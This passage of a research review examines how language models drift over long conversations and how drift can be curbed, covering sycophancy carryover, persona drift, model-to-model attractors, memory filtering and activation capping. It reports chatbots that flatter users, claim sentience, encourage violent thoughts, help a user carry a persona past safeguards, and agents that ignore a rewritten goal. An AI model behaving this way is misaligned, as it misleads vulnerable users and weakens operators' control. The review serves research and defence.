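ContextEcho measures how a model talks about itself and its preferences. In a wider set of 25 questions, the gap was largest for questions about relationships, such as "Are we friends?", at 0.63, and only 0.09 for questions about identity, such as "Who are you?" A model that starts calling its user a friend may also be more inclined to flatter them, but the benchmark doesn't test that, and none of its questions gave the model an occasion to insult anyone.

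The drift gap, which is based on five questions about preferences, is also a poor guide to practical problems. The researchers told four Claude models to output one command with no introduction. Opus 4.1, which had no drift gap, typically wrote 7 to 10 times as much after real sessions as after filler. Haiku 4.5, which had the largest gap of the four, wrote only 1.5 to 2.8 times as much.

### When words settle and actions keep changing

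Geng and colleagues measured what models did as well as what they said. For example, they could pair a question about veganism with a task that required choosing a restaurant. The table shows how often a model's stated belief and its action changed after ten rounds of debate with another model, and after reading long political texts.

| Model | Debate: stated belief | Debate: action | Reading: stated belief | Reading: action |
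|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

After a debate, GPT-5 changed its stated views more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4, but the two models changed their actions about equally often. Measuring only stated views would therefore badly underestimate the debate's effect on Claude.

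The researchers also had another model try to persuade these two models over up to ten rounds, using either facts or appeals to empathy. The two models' stated beliefs changed in the early rounds and then levelled off, while their actions kept changing. If an operator checks an agent only by occasionally asking for its views, its answers may therefore look settled while its choices are still changing.

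Reading longer extracts from conservative texts, up to 80,000 tokens, generally shifted the models' political views further. Progressive texts shifted them either early or hardly at all, perhaps because most of the models already leaned progressive and had less room to move in that direction.

Individual arguments may matter less than the general slant of a text. In a test on a few selected texts and topics, conservative material changed Grok 4's answers to 90% of the questions. The figure was still 90% after the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences most related to each question. Those sentences alone changed between 77% and 90% of the answers, so either the slant or the specific content seems to be enough to change Grok's answers.

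These percentages count every changed answer, including any that would have changed if the researchers had simply asked twice. The design also doesn't separate sycophancy from ordinary persuasion. Still, these results are some of the best evidence that an agent's actions can keep shifting over a conversation. ContextEcho's questions about favourite languages would not have revealed this shift.

### Conversations between models

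The other participant in a long conversation may also be a model. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) studied pairs of models that debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Some pairs were copies of the same model, and others were different models. The researchers converted every reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style, so that similar replies have similar lists.

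Replies from copies of the same model started close to those of other models and gradually moved to an area of their own. By the last turn, each model's replies were closer to one another than to those of the most similar other model. This also happened when neither side had a position to defend, so the debate format wasn't the cause. Ko and Geiping call these areas *attractors*, by analogy with physical systems that settle into the same state from different starting points. Their debates stopped at turn 20, so they don't show whether the replies would have stayed in these areas.

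When two different models talked, each usually moved part of the way towards the other. The researchers measured this with a *partnerward pull*:

α = (*m* − *s*_A) · (*s*_B − *s*_A) / |*s*_B − *s*_A|²

Here *m* is where model A ended up after debating model B, and *s*_A and *s*_B are where A and B each end up after debating a copy of themselves. An α of 0 means A finished no closer to B's usual style than it would have without B, and an α of 1 means A fully reached that style. Claude Haiku moved least, with an average α of 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with 0.665. In general, then, the more easily influenced model in a pair will shift more toward its partner's style than its partner will shift toward it.

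On average, two partners ended up 23.6% closer together than their separate attractors were. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended up 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up very slightly further apart. Most models also moved a long way in directions that pointed towards neither attractor, so a developer can't predict a pair's behaviour just by averaging the two attractors.

Some of the habits that spread are relevant to sycophancy. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more likely to praise the other speaker or the conversation. Claude Haiku made its partners comment more on the conversation itself. Grok 4.1 was the most adversarial model when paired with a copy of itself, but in four of its five pairings, its style moved further towards its partner's than the reverse. Hostility doesn't seem to spread more easily than other styles, although a polite policy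 debate is a weak test of this.

The agents' opinions changed differently from their style. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models often softened the position they were defending, and GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes ended up supporting it. Grok kept an extreme position throughout. Two agents can sound alike without agreeing, so a similar tone is weak evidence that one has persuaded the other.

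The most extreme case that Ko and Geiping describe comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In at least 90% of conversations between two copies, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanging symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy responded to the other's warmth with slightly more warmth, and the small increases added up. This would be gradual accumulation, and a kind of sycophancy with no human present. Developers who let agents talk to each other, as on Moltbook, should test them in pairs, because a model that behaves well with people may behave differently with a copy of itself.

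### Long chats in released products

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, in long ones, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might give a crisis hotline number when a user first mentions suicidal intentions, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks the safeguards. The model's weights stay fixed during a chat, so the company must mean that the context reduces the training's effect.

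This is an important admission from the company with the most data, but it is vague. It includes no failure rates for short and long chats and no cause. It also leaves open whether the model gets worse as messages accumulate or just has more chances to fail. A model with a constant 1% chance of a bad answer to each sensitive message would fail at least once in about 63% of chats with 100 such messages, compared with 1% of chats with only one.

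*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and some had already appeared in news stories. The researchers drew up 28 labels for what users and chatbots did, and used a Gemini model to apply them to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the researchers' about as well as the researchers' labels matched each other.

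More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot wrongly presented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. This is an example, from real conversations rather than a laboratory, of agreement with the user leading to hostility towards third parties. However, the researchers selected these conversations because they had gone badly, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary users.

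Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues suggest that safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on, and also that these topics may keep people talking. One of their results favours the second explanation, because messages that expressed romance or friendship tended to come before a long stretch of further conversation. Affection and conversation length could also reinforce each other.

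Users can also change during these conversations. One user in Moore and colleagues' study discussed supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics, then tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet. A chatbot can seem to drift when it is only responding to more extreme messages. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that a sycophantic chatbot could lead even a perfectly rational user into a false belief. This could happen without the chatbot becoming more sycophantic, as long as it kept agreeing while the user's confidence grew.

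Starting a new chat doesn't always end a spiral. Another participant in the log study asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, and the chatbot supplied one. The user pasted the message into several conversations, revising it along the way. It served as a homemade personality file, allowing a persona from one long conversation to appear at the start of the next.

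In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also said the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer and more difficult conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further changes to help ChatGPT notice risks that emerge over time. OpenAI has also described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

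A reliability of 95% is hard to interpret without knowing what the company counted. If it applies to whole conversations, one difficult conversation in twenty goes wrong at some point. If it applies to single replies, a conversation with twenty difficult moments would contain one bad reply on average, and the people most at risk are likely to have the longest conversations.

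## How early context keeps its influence

An insult in a user's first message can change the model's first reply, which then becomes evidence for the second. The simple Bayesian formula doesn't capture this effect because it takes the whole text as given, while in a real conversation the model writes half of the turns. The formula adds up the evidence regardless of position, so under it an insult in the first message should affect the tenth reply exactly as much as the same insult in the tenth message.

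### A toy example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A persona score works like log odds, so the model replies as the polite assistant when the score is zero or below and as a hostile character when it is above zero. The score starts at −2. One hostile user message adds 3, and the other user messages add nothing. Each hostile reply then adds 1, and each polite reply subtracts 1. The table shows the score after each reply.

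| Position of the hostile message | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 |
| Second | −3 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Third | −3 | −4 | −2 | −3 |
| Last | −3 | −4 | −5 | −3 |

When the hostile message comes first, it raises the score from −2 to +1, and four rude replies then raise it to +5. When the message comes last, three polite replies have already lowered the score to −5. The message raises it only to −2, so the fourth reply is also polite and lowers it to −3. The score is the log odds of the hostile character, so +5 means a 99% probability of that character and −3 means 5%. If replies didn't affect the score, it would end at +1, or 73%, wherever the message came.

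The model's rudeness also gets harder to reverse over time. After the first rude reply, a kind message worth −3 would lower the score from +2 to −1, making the model polite again. In the fourth turn, the same message would only lower the score from +4 to +1, and the model would still be rude.

The all-or-nothing rule exaggerates the effect, but order can matter without it. Suppose the model picks a character at random for each reply, according to the current probabilities, and then updates those probabilities by Bayes' theorem, treating its own reply like any other evidence. Rude replies raise the probability of the hostile character and polite ones lower it, but on average these changes cancel out. If a hostile message at the start raises that probability from 12% to 73%, the average across conversations stays at 73%. If the message comes after many replies instead, the average stays near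 12%, because nearly every conversation has already settled close to 0% or 100% and the message changes little.

### The model's own replies as evidence

Both versions assume that a model treats its replies as evidence. Armstrong (2026) tested this in *Written Once, Read Differently* by giving 22 open models pairs of yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong filled in the model's first answer as "Yes" in one prompt and "No" in the other, then measured the difference in the log odds of a "yes" to the second question. The prompts differed only in that single token, so it must have caused any change.

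The first answer affected the second, and the effect depended largely on one direction in each model's internal activity. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect, while removing a random one left most of it. But in three instruction-trained models, pushing the activity towards "yes" moved the second answer towards "no" for 14 to 49% of questions. The toy example's assumption that every reply strengthens the persona behind it is therefore too simple.

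Mistakes seem to reinforce themselves more reliably. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports an experiment that planted errors in a model's history. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and larger models without step-by-step reasoning had the same problem. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), the planted mistakes were picked at random from a list of possible answers, so the model might never have made them itself. Models often repeated them anyway, and became more susceptible as the number of bad turns grew.

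A model can recognise a mistake in its context and still do worse because of it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) examined cases where a model correctly judged a draft to be wrong before trying again. Some models in the Nemotron family did better than they would have without the draft, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse. If tone works the same way, a model that apologises for an insult may remain more likely to insult someone, because the insult is still in its context.

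These experiments measured accuracy, and there is less evidence about manners. However, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that both stylistic habits and errors spread from one reply to the next. In one of their examples, a user asked for code that used one method of analysis and later asked for another. The model kept a setting that suited only the first method, but it wrote correct code when the researchers removed its earlier reply.

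### How sticky are sycophancy and refusal?

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured whether a behaviour in one reply predicts the same behaviour in the next. They treated each conversation as a *Markov chain*, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The two states are that the behaviour is present (+) or absent (−), and the measure of stickiness is

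trace = *P*(+ | +) + *P*(− | −)

The trace is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference and 2 if the model never changes state. On one set of harmful requests, models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after any other reply, so the trace is 0.90 + (1 − 0.33) = 1.57.

The average trace was 1.31 across three open models and six sets of questions. But the researchers had grouped similar questions together, and a run of requests for bomb-making instructions should produce a run of refusals even if the model has no memory. When they shuffled the questions, most of the stickiness disappeared. Simhi and colleagues conclude that carryover needs a coherent conversation, but the grouping of similar questions could also have produced much of the original result.

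They partly addressed this by comparing replies to the same question after different previous states, but only with Llama-3.1-8B. The table's last column is the sum of the two probabilities they report for that test.

| Behaviour | Trace with similar questions in sequence, three models | Trace with the question held fixed, Llama only |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.05 |
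| Sycophancy, user suggests the right answer | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| False answers, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| False answers, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.03 |

Holding the question fixed removes most of the stickiness of refusal but hardly any of the stickiness of agreeing with a wrong answer. The comparison is rough because the columns cover different models, but it suggests that sycophancy carries over a little from one reply to the next, at least in Llama. In the sorted conversations, the models were sycophantic towards a mistaken user 25% of the time after a sycophantic reply and 11% of the time otherwise. With mistaken users, the trace was only 1.05 for GPT-5 and 0.99 for Claude Opus 4.5, so Opus showed no carryover.

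Simhi and colleagues describe the effect as a "geometric trap". A model's average activations with and without a behaviour point in different directions, and the angle between them tends to be larger for more persistent behaviours (correlation 0.78). Refusal has both high persistence and a large angle, which probably accounts for much of the correlation. It also doesn't show that a large angle makes a behaviour persist.

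"Trap" is a strong word for a trace of 1.31. In a chain with two states, the influence of the starting state is multiplied by the trace minus 1 at every turn, so 31% remains after one turn, 10% after two and 3% after three. The real decay is somewhat slower, because replies two and three turns back also had some influence. Even so, at this rate the first message of a long conversation could not influence the hundredth reply through carryover.

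### The first turn and the latest message

Lu and colleagues have evidence both for and against a lasting influence. In their test, Qwen played a role and then received a harmful request. They combined 275 roles with 10 questions to make 2,750 opening turns, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The farther the first reply was from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis, the more often the second reply tended to be harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The first reply's position therefore accounts for 15 to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful second replies.

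In the researchers' open-ended conversations, the latest user message had the most influence on where the next reply fell on the axis. They converted 15,000 messages into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and used these to predict the reply's position. The latest message alone explained 53 to 77% of the variation in position (*R*²). It explained only 10% of the change from the previous reply, perhaps because most conversations stayed on one subject and the position changed little in any consistent direction.

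These findings are compatible because the tests varied different things. The first test gave every role the same harmful requests, so the latest message could not explain why one role gave more harmful answers than another. The system prompt that assigned the role also stayed in the context, so some of the lasting influence came from that instruction, and the first reply may have added nothing. In the open-ended conversations, messages ranged from requests for a checklist to confessions of distress, so the latest message could account for much more of the variation in the model's behavior. The latest message also reflected some of the earlier conversation, since what a user writes in the tenth message depends on the first nine.

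If this is right, earlier context should matter most when the latest message leaves the model some choice in how to respond. Suppose a tenant has spent an hour trading insults with a letting agency's AI agent. If he then asks for a plumber's phone number, the agent will probably just give it, because an ordinary task brings back the assistant persona. If he asks what it thinks of his chances in court, the agent could answer in many ways, and the quarrel could influence which answer he gets.

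Other evidence also shows that answers depend on more than the latest message. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared answers based on the whole conversation with answers based on only its last message, and estimated that 44.7% differed materially. The whole conversation produced a better answer in 36.2% of cases and a worse one in 6.0%. Most of the influence of earlier messages is therefore useful, as when a user mentions a nut allergy and asks for a recipe five messages later.

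*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly the influence fades. Simulated users told four models increasingly personal things, including fears and panic attacks, and then returned to everyday topics. At the end of the personal stretch, 38 measures of the models' behaviour differed from those in conversations that had stayed superficial. After four more everyday messages, 30 of the differences remained, at a median of 58% of their original size. This means each message removed about 13% of what remained. At this rate, about half of an effect would be gone after five messages and over 90% after twenty.

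Sometimes the model remembered earlier information but still responded as the assistant, with no change of persona. In one conversation, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks while working on a project. Several messages later, the user mentioned looking for the project's marking criteria, and the model advised stopping if the search set off another attack. An operator might welcome that reply or find it intrusive.

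Behaviour can also last because its cause is still present. In the coding sessions that Ding and colleagues studied, behaviour shifted early and stayed shifted, but real work filled the context throughout. That ongoing work could have sustained the shift without any lasting influence from the first few steps.

### The user's reactions

An early reply can also influence later ones through the user. If a model flatters someone, they may become warmer and more agreeable, which invites more flattery. *PRISM-X* (2026) looked for this loop in conversations between 505 people and several models, with another model scoring every turn for sycophancy from 1 to 10. Each extra point in a model's reply predicted a rise of 0.057 points in the user's next message, and each extra point in a user's message predicted a rise of 0.151 points in the model's next reply.

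The loop exists but is very weak. Multiplying the two figures shows that an extra point of flattery comes back through the user as only 0.009 points. The conversations were also short, and most people almost never flattered the model.

Simulated users were much more sycophantic than people, and when they became more so, the model became less sycophantic in its next reply. Studies of long conversations often use simulated users, as Kwok and colleagues did, so such studies could get this part of the process wrong.

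Users' beliefs can change as well as their manners. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* presents a mathematical model in which a user's false belief can still grow when the chatbot is prevented from making things up.

Users' hostility is much more persistent than their flattery. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, analysed 777,453 English conversations from 2023 with 25 models, using a word list to identify hostile language. If a user's message contained hostile language, the odds that their next message did too were about 27 times higher. In conversations with at least twelve user messages, the rate of insults, threats and similar language rose from 0.53% in the second message to 1.25% in the twelfth.

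Hostile messages were also more common after an apology from the model (3.16%) than after other replies (1.66%). Apologies often follow failures, so people may be angry about the failure rather than the apology. The word list also produced many false alarms, and some users are rude from beginning to end. But whatever its cause, persistent rudeness from the user gives the model a new reason to be hostile at every turn, even if the first insult has no lasting influence.

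### Summaries, memories and edited files

Compaction summaries, memory files and personality files like the matplotlib agent's can preserve early context after the original conversation is gone. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces instructions that tell an agent to write down its opinions and lessons, because "mental notes" disappear when a session restarts and files don't.

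In the toy example, such a note changes the starting score. If the note adds 3, the next session begins at +1, and the model is hostile from its first reply even though nobody has been rude to it.

Deleting a combative line from a personality file may not be enough if the agent has acted on it for a while. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini a file that described it as careful, then replaced this with one that told it to be brief and decisive. The agent stored memories while using the new file, after which Tallam restored the original. A judge model scored how strongly the agent showed the new character on five tasks, such as deciding whether to release an urgent software fix. The score was 2.0 with the original file and no memories, 7.0 with the new file and its memories, and 5.4 after Tallam restored the original file but kept the memories. The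 share of the change that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

This is a small test of one model, and the memories came from conversations in which users had asked for speed and confidence. The agent may only have been following those wishes. To find out whether the edited file mattered, Tallam would have to run an agent through the same conversations with the original file throughout. If its final score was also near 5.4, the users' preferences alone would explain the result.

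*MicroVerse* (2026) describes a simulation that makes such changes easier to trace. Every agent has an initial profile that it can't edit and a current one that it can, and both appear in its context whenever it makes a decision. The agent can revise its current profile only after accumulating enough important memories, and the software records that profile at regular intervals.

Early text can also disappear by accident. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) discusses agents whose software failed to reload the persona in the system prompt when a session resumed. The old conversation still showed the persona, but what happened next determined whether the agent kept to it.

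### Inheriting another agent's history

A model can also take over a conversation that another model started. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) simulated a hedge fund run by an agent. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, while news and messages pressed it to reduce emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini drifted from its profit goal and moved money into low-emission stocks. Newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, hardly drifted in 30 steps.

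The researchers then had each newer model take over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally moved even further from the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently, and in a harder version of the task only GPT-5.1 did. A model that behaves well from a fresh start may therefore behave badly when it takes over an agent with a bad history.

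The models inherited a portfolio as well as a transcript. In the harder version, many of them invested new money correctly but failed to sell the stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought. This counted as drift, but it looks more like failing to undo earlier purchases than adopting a new goal. An inherited history had a quite different effect in a second simulation, of a hospital emergency room, so the results may not apply to other kinds of work.

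Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own histories. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt at the start of the context to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, so their earlier behaviour outweighed the new instruction. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, and Claude with reasoning did so in most runs. None of these tests involved insults or flattery, but an operator who edits a system prompt mid-session to make an agent more polite could have the same problem.

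### Separating order from content

Few experiments have varied order alone. Kwok and colleagues came closest by reordering personal disclosures while keeping their average depth, their greatest depth and the position of the deepest one the same. Reordering made a significant difference in only 5 of 416 comparisons in one test and 1 of 416 in another. Moving the deepest disclosure made a difference in 8 of 375. Varying both the depth of the disclosures and the time spent on them at once made a difference in 85 of 416.

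These results are evidence against strong order effects, at least for personal disclosures. However, the researchers generated new conversations for each order, so the wording changed too, and none of the disclosures was an attack on the model. In the toy example, order matters only if a message is strong enough to change the next reply from polite to rude, and a confession of loneliness may never be strong enough to do that.

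Factual answers are somewhat more sensitive to turn order. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) found that rearranging the turns of artificial dialogues changed 8.5 to 18.5% of two models' answers. The researchers treat this as a secondary result because their scoring methods varied.

A model's own tendencies can also outweigh a shared opening. In debates that Ko and Geiping ran, repeated runs of the same model ended similarly. But every opening was neutral, so we don't know whether a hostile one would have changed how the debates ended.

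When researchers test hostile messages, they usually change order and content together. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) sent eight model configurations five increasingly abusive messages. The models never broke off the conversation in the first three turns, but they did in 4 of 384 replies at the fourth turn and 62 of 384 at the fifth. Because the last message was also the worst, the models may have been reacting either to that message alone or to the accumulated abuse.

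A better experiment would use one hostile message and twenty neutral ones that make sense in any order. In one condition, the hostile message comes first and ten neutral ones follow it. In the other, ten neutral messages come before it and ten after. The hostile message is then equally far from the end in both conditions, so recency can't explain a difference. Every run would end with the same open-ended question, such as a request for an opinion of a colleague's work, and the experimenter would count hostile answers over several hundred runs. Conversations of both lengths without the hostile message would show the effect of length alone.

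The experimenter should run each condition twice, once with the model writing its own replies and once with neutral replies written in advance. Suppose the hostile message has more effect when it comes first. If this happens only when the model writes its own replies, those replies are carrying the message's influence forward, as in the toy example. If it also happens with the prewritten replies, the model must be giving extra weight to the opening itself. The experimenter could then replace the scripted user messages with messages from real people, who might answer a rude reply with another insult, and measure how much their reactions add to the effect.

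## Ways to keep behaviour steady, and how well they work

If text in the context window can pull a model away from the assistant persona, more text may bring it back. This remedy needs the least access, since anyone who can send the model a message can try it. The other measures require access to the model's internal activity, its memory, or the software that carries out an agent's actions.

### A reminder in the conversation

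Ding and colleagues tried to reverse the shift they had found in long programming sessions with an *anchor*, a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens that their software inserted once. It consists of two user messages, each followed by a reply. In one message, the user reminds the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no experience of continuity between sessions and no opinions about the user. In the other, the user asks for a command on a single line with no introduction, and the reply demonstrates that format.

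The anchor raised nearly all the models' scores to almost 3 on a 0-to-3 scale for sounding like the default assistant. In ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, answers averaged 1.54 without the anchor and 2.91 with it, and the effect was still there about a hundred messages later.

Much of this is expected, because the anchor includes a statement that the model has no preferences. A model that then declines to name a favourite programming language is partly following a recent instruction. The real session had hardly affected Claude Opus 4.1, but its score still rose from 0.93 to 2.77 with the anchor, so the anchor gave Opus a new manner instead of restoring its old one.

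Placebo exchanges with the same structure but unrelated content, such as converting two kilometres to metres, raised Sonnet 5's score to between 1.90 and 2.16. Any short, orderly exchange thus helps a little, and the anchor's wording accounts for most of the remaining improvement. The wording made little or no difference on four strict formatting tasks that the anchor does not cover, such as writing a table with an exact header. Sonnet 5 followed the format 82.1% of the time with no insertion, 90.2% with the anchor and 89.4% with a placebo, and most of the gain had disappeared a hundred messages later.

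Giving the same instruction before the session and again just before the question worked as well as the anchor, with a score of 2.99. That takes about twice as many tokens and requires access to the start of the context. Reminders can also have side effects. With the identity reminder alone, models answered the questions about themselves as intended but obeyed the request for a bare command only about 30% of the time, because they added explanations.

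None of these tests involved flattery or insults. A letting agency that wants its AI agent to stay civil with angry tenants would need a different anchor and have to test it on angry messages.

### When to remind, and what to say

Leins and colleagues compared the timing and content of reminders in their September 2026 study of models playing students with ADHD. Every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms out of 54 on a questionnaire. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns, so the models had largely lost the assigned character.

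Some conversations received reminders after turns 8, 16 and 24. In others, the software sent a reminder only when the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. The table shows how fast the score fell once reminders could take effect.

| Inserted text | Timing | Points lost per four turns | Reduction in drift rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.39 | None |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed | 1.86 | 22% |
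| Two-sentence reminder | After drift | 1.74 | 27% |
| Full persona description | Fixed | 1.56 | 35% |
| Full persona description | After drift | 1.47 | 38% |
| New instruction about specific behaviours | After drift | 0.32 | 87% |

Reminding the model only when it drifted gave no significant advantage over reminding it on a fixed schedule, and usually took at least as many reminders. Repeating the whole description worked somewhat better than telling the model to remember it.

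The most effective method used a separate model to compare the latest ratings with the first ones and write a few sentences about what the student should show more or less of. The 87% figure slightly overstates its effect because it leaves out the early decline before any reminder. Over the whole conversation, the median fall was 6.9 points, compared with 21.0 without reminders, a reduction of about two thirds. The separate model also used the same ratings that the researchers used to measure success, so its advice could target those ratings directly. The method is expensive to run because five models have to monitor one conversation.

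Reminders wore off quickly. The score fell by about five points from one rating to the next when there was no reminder between them, and hardly changed when there was one. The software deleted each reminder after the next reply, whereas Ding and colleagues left their anchor in the context, which may be why its effect lasted longer.

This study kept models in an assigned role, so its percentages may not carry over to the assistant persona. The advantage of specific feedback seems likely to carry over. For example, a flattering model can act more easily on "You have praised the last six drafts, so name the weakest paragraph in this one" than on "Stay honest."

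### Limiting the model's internal activity

*Activation capping* changes the model's calculations instead of its text. Lu and colleagues measure the projection of each token's activations on the Assistant Axis and raise it if it falls below a set minimum:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

*h* stands for the activations at one layer, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection, and *τ* is the minimum. If the projection is at least *τ*, the last term is zero and *h* doesn't change. Otherwise, the formula adds just enough of *v* to raise the projection to *τ*.

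The earlier example of a model with two activations shows the arithmetic. The direction from pirate to assistant was (3, −4), which becomes (0.6, −0.8) at length 1. Suppose *τ* is 1. A reply at (3, 2) has a projection of 0.2, which is 0.8 too low. The formula adds 0.8 × (0.6, −0.8), moving the reply to (3.48, 1.36), where the projection is exactly 1. The average assistant reply, at (4, 1), has a projection of 1.6 and stays where it is. Ordinary steering would have pushed both. (The "cap" is really a lower limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls this version a floor and keeps "cap" for an upper limit.)

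Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with 1,100 combinations of a harmful request and a prompt that assigned a persona likely to grant it. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. With these settings, harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, and the models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers tried many settings and picked these by their results on the same tests, so the benefit could be smaller on new prompts.

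They then replayed their troubling conversations with capping on. Qwen stopped encouraging the user who believed he was awakening its consciousness. In another conversation, Llama had endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised the message as a sign of serious distress. The replays reused the original user messages, but a real user might have argued with the more cautious replies, which would have made the conversation harder for the capped model.

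Lu and colleagues set the threshold at about the assistant's average projection, which suggests that capping also slightly adjusts many ordinary replies. A lower threshold would interfere less but allow more drift.

People who use closed models such as Claude or GPT cannot apply capping because they have no access to the activations. The developer could apply it, but Lu and colleagues describe running such methods in a released product as an open challenge. Steering can also have unexpected effects. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tests a different direction, one that tracked the assistant's preferences. Steering along it while the model was playing an evil character seemed to make the character more evil, so a direction found in the assistant persona may not return the model to that persona.

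### Filtering and rewriting memory

Operators can change what a memory system keeps even if the model is closed. Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0, the commercial system that had stored users' misconceptions without the assistant's corrections. They also checked whether GPT-5.2 could still answer questions about long past conversations, because a memory system that forgot everything would never cause sycophancy.

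| Change to Mem0 | Sycophancy, moral questions | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Correct recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 7.8% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 5.8% | 72.6% |
| Storing the assistant's messages too | 20.3% | 5.6% | 75.2% |
| Prose summary instead of notes | 12.8% | 4.7% | 75.7% |

The two changes that kept the assistant's side of the conversation reduced sycophancy more than the warning did, and recall improved slightly. To make Mem0 store the assistant's messages, the researchers relabelled them as the user's. This crude trick could lead the system to record the assistant's opinions as the user's. The weakness of the summaries is that nothing reconciles an old summary with new information.

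A *memory gate* acts later, just before the model receives its memories. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues, 2026), a classifier model labelled each memory as a belief, a preference or a fact about the user, and decided whether the question called for objective or personal information. A fixed table then determined whether to keep, drop or rewrite each memory. A rewritten memory might begin, "This records a belief the user holds, not an established fact".

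They tested the gate on four small open models with *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which a model may need to ignore, limit, update or follow a memory. Dropping every memory produced the least sycophancy, but Llama 3.1 8B was then only 13.5% accurate, compared with 44.0% with the gate. Some tasks ask for a personalised answer, which a model can hardly give without memories.

The gate made all four models less sycophantic on factual questions. It helped much less when a memory conflicted with evidence in front of the model, where sycophancy stayed at 70% or more. It was not reliably better than rewriting every memory with a label. Sharma and colleagues also steered the models away from sycophancy while the gate was on. Llama's rate fell from 35.8% to 31.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant, so steering may have added nothing to the gate's effect.

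*MemAdapter* (2026) points out that true memories can cause sycophancy too, so a filter that looks only for false ones will miss them. A note that a user is vegetarian may be correct and useful for recipes, but it should not affect an answer about how much protein beef contains. Another approach is to train models so that a user's profile in the context changes their reasoning less. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) tested two such methods and found that they made different trade-offs between reducing this drift and preserving general ability.

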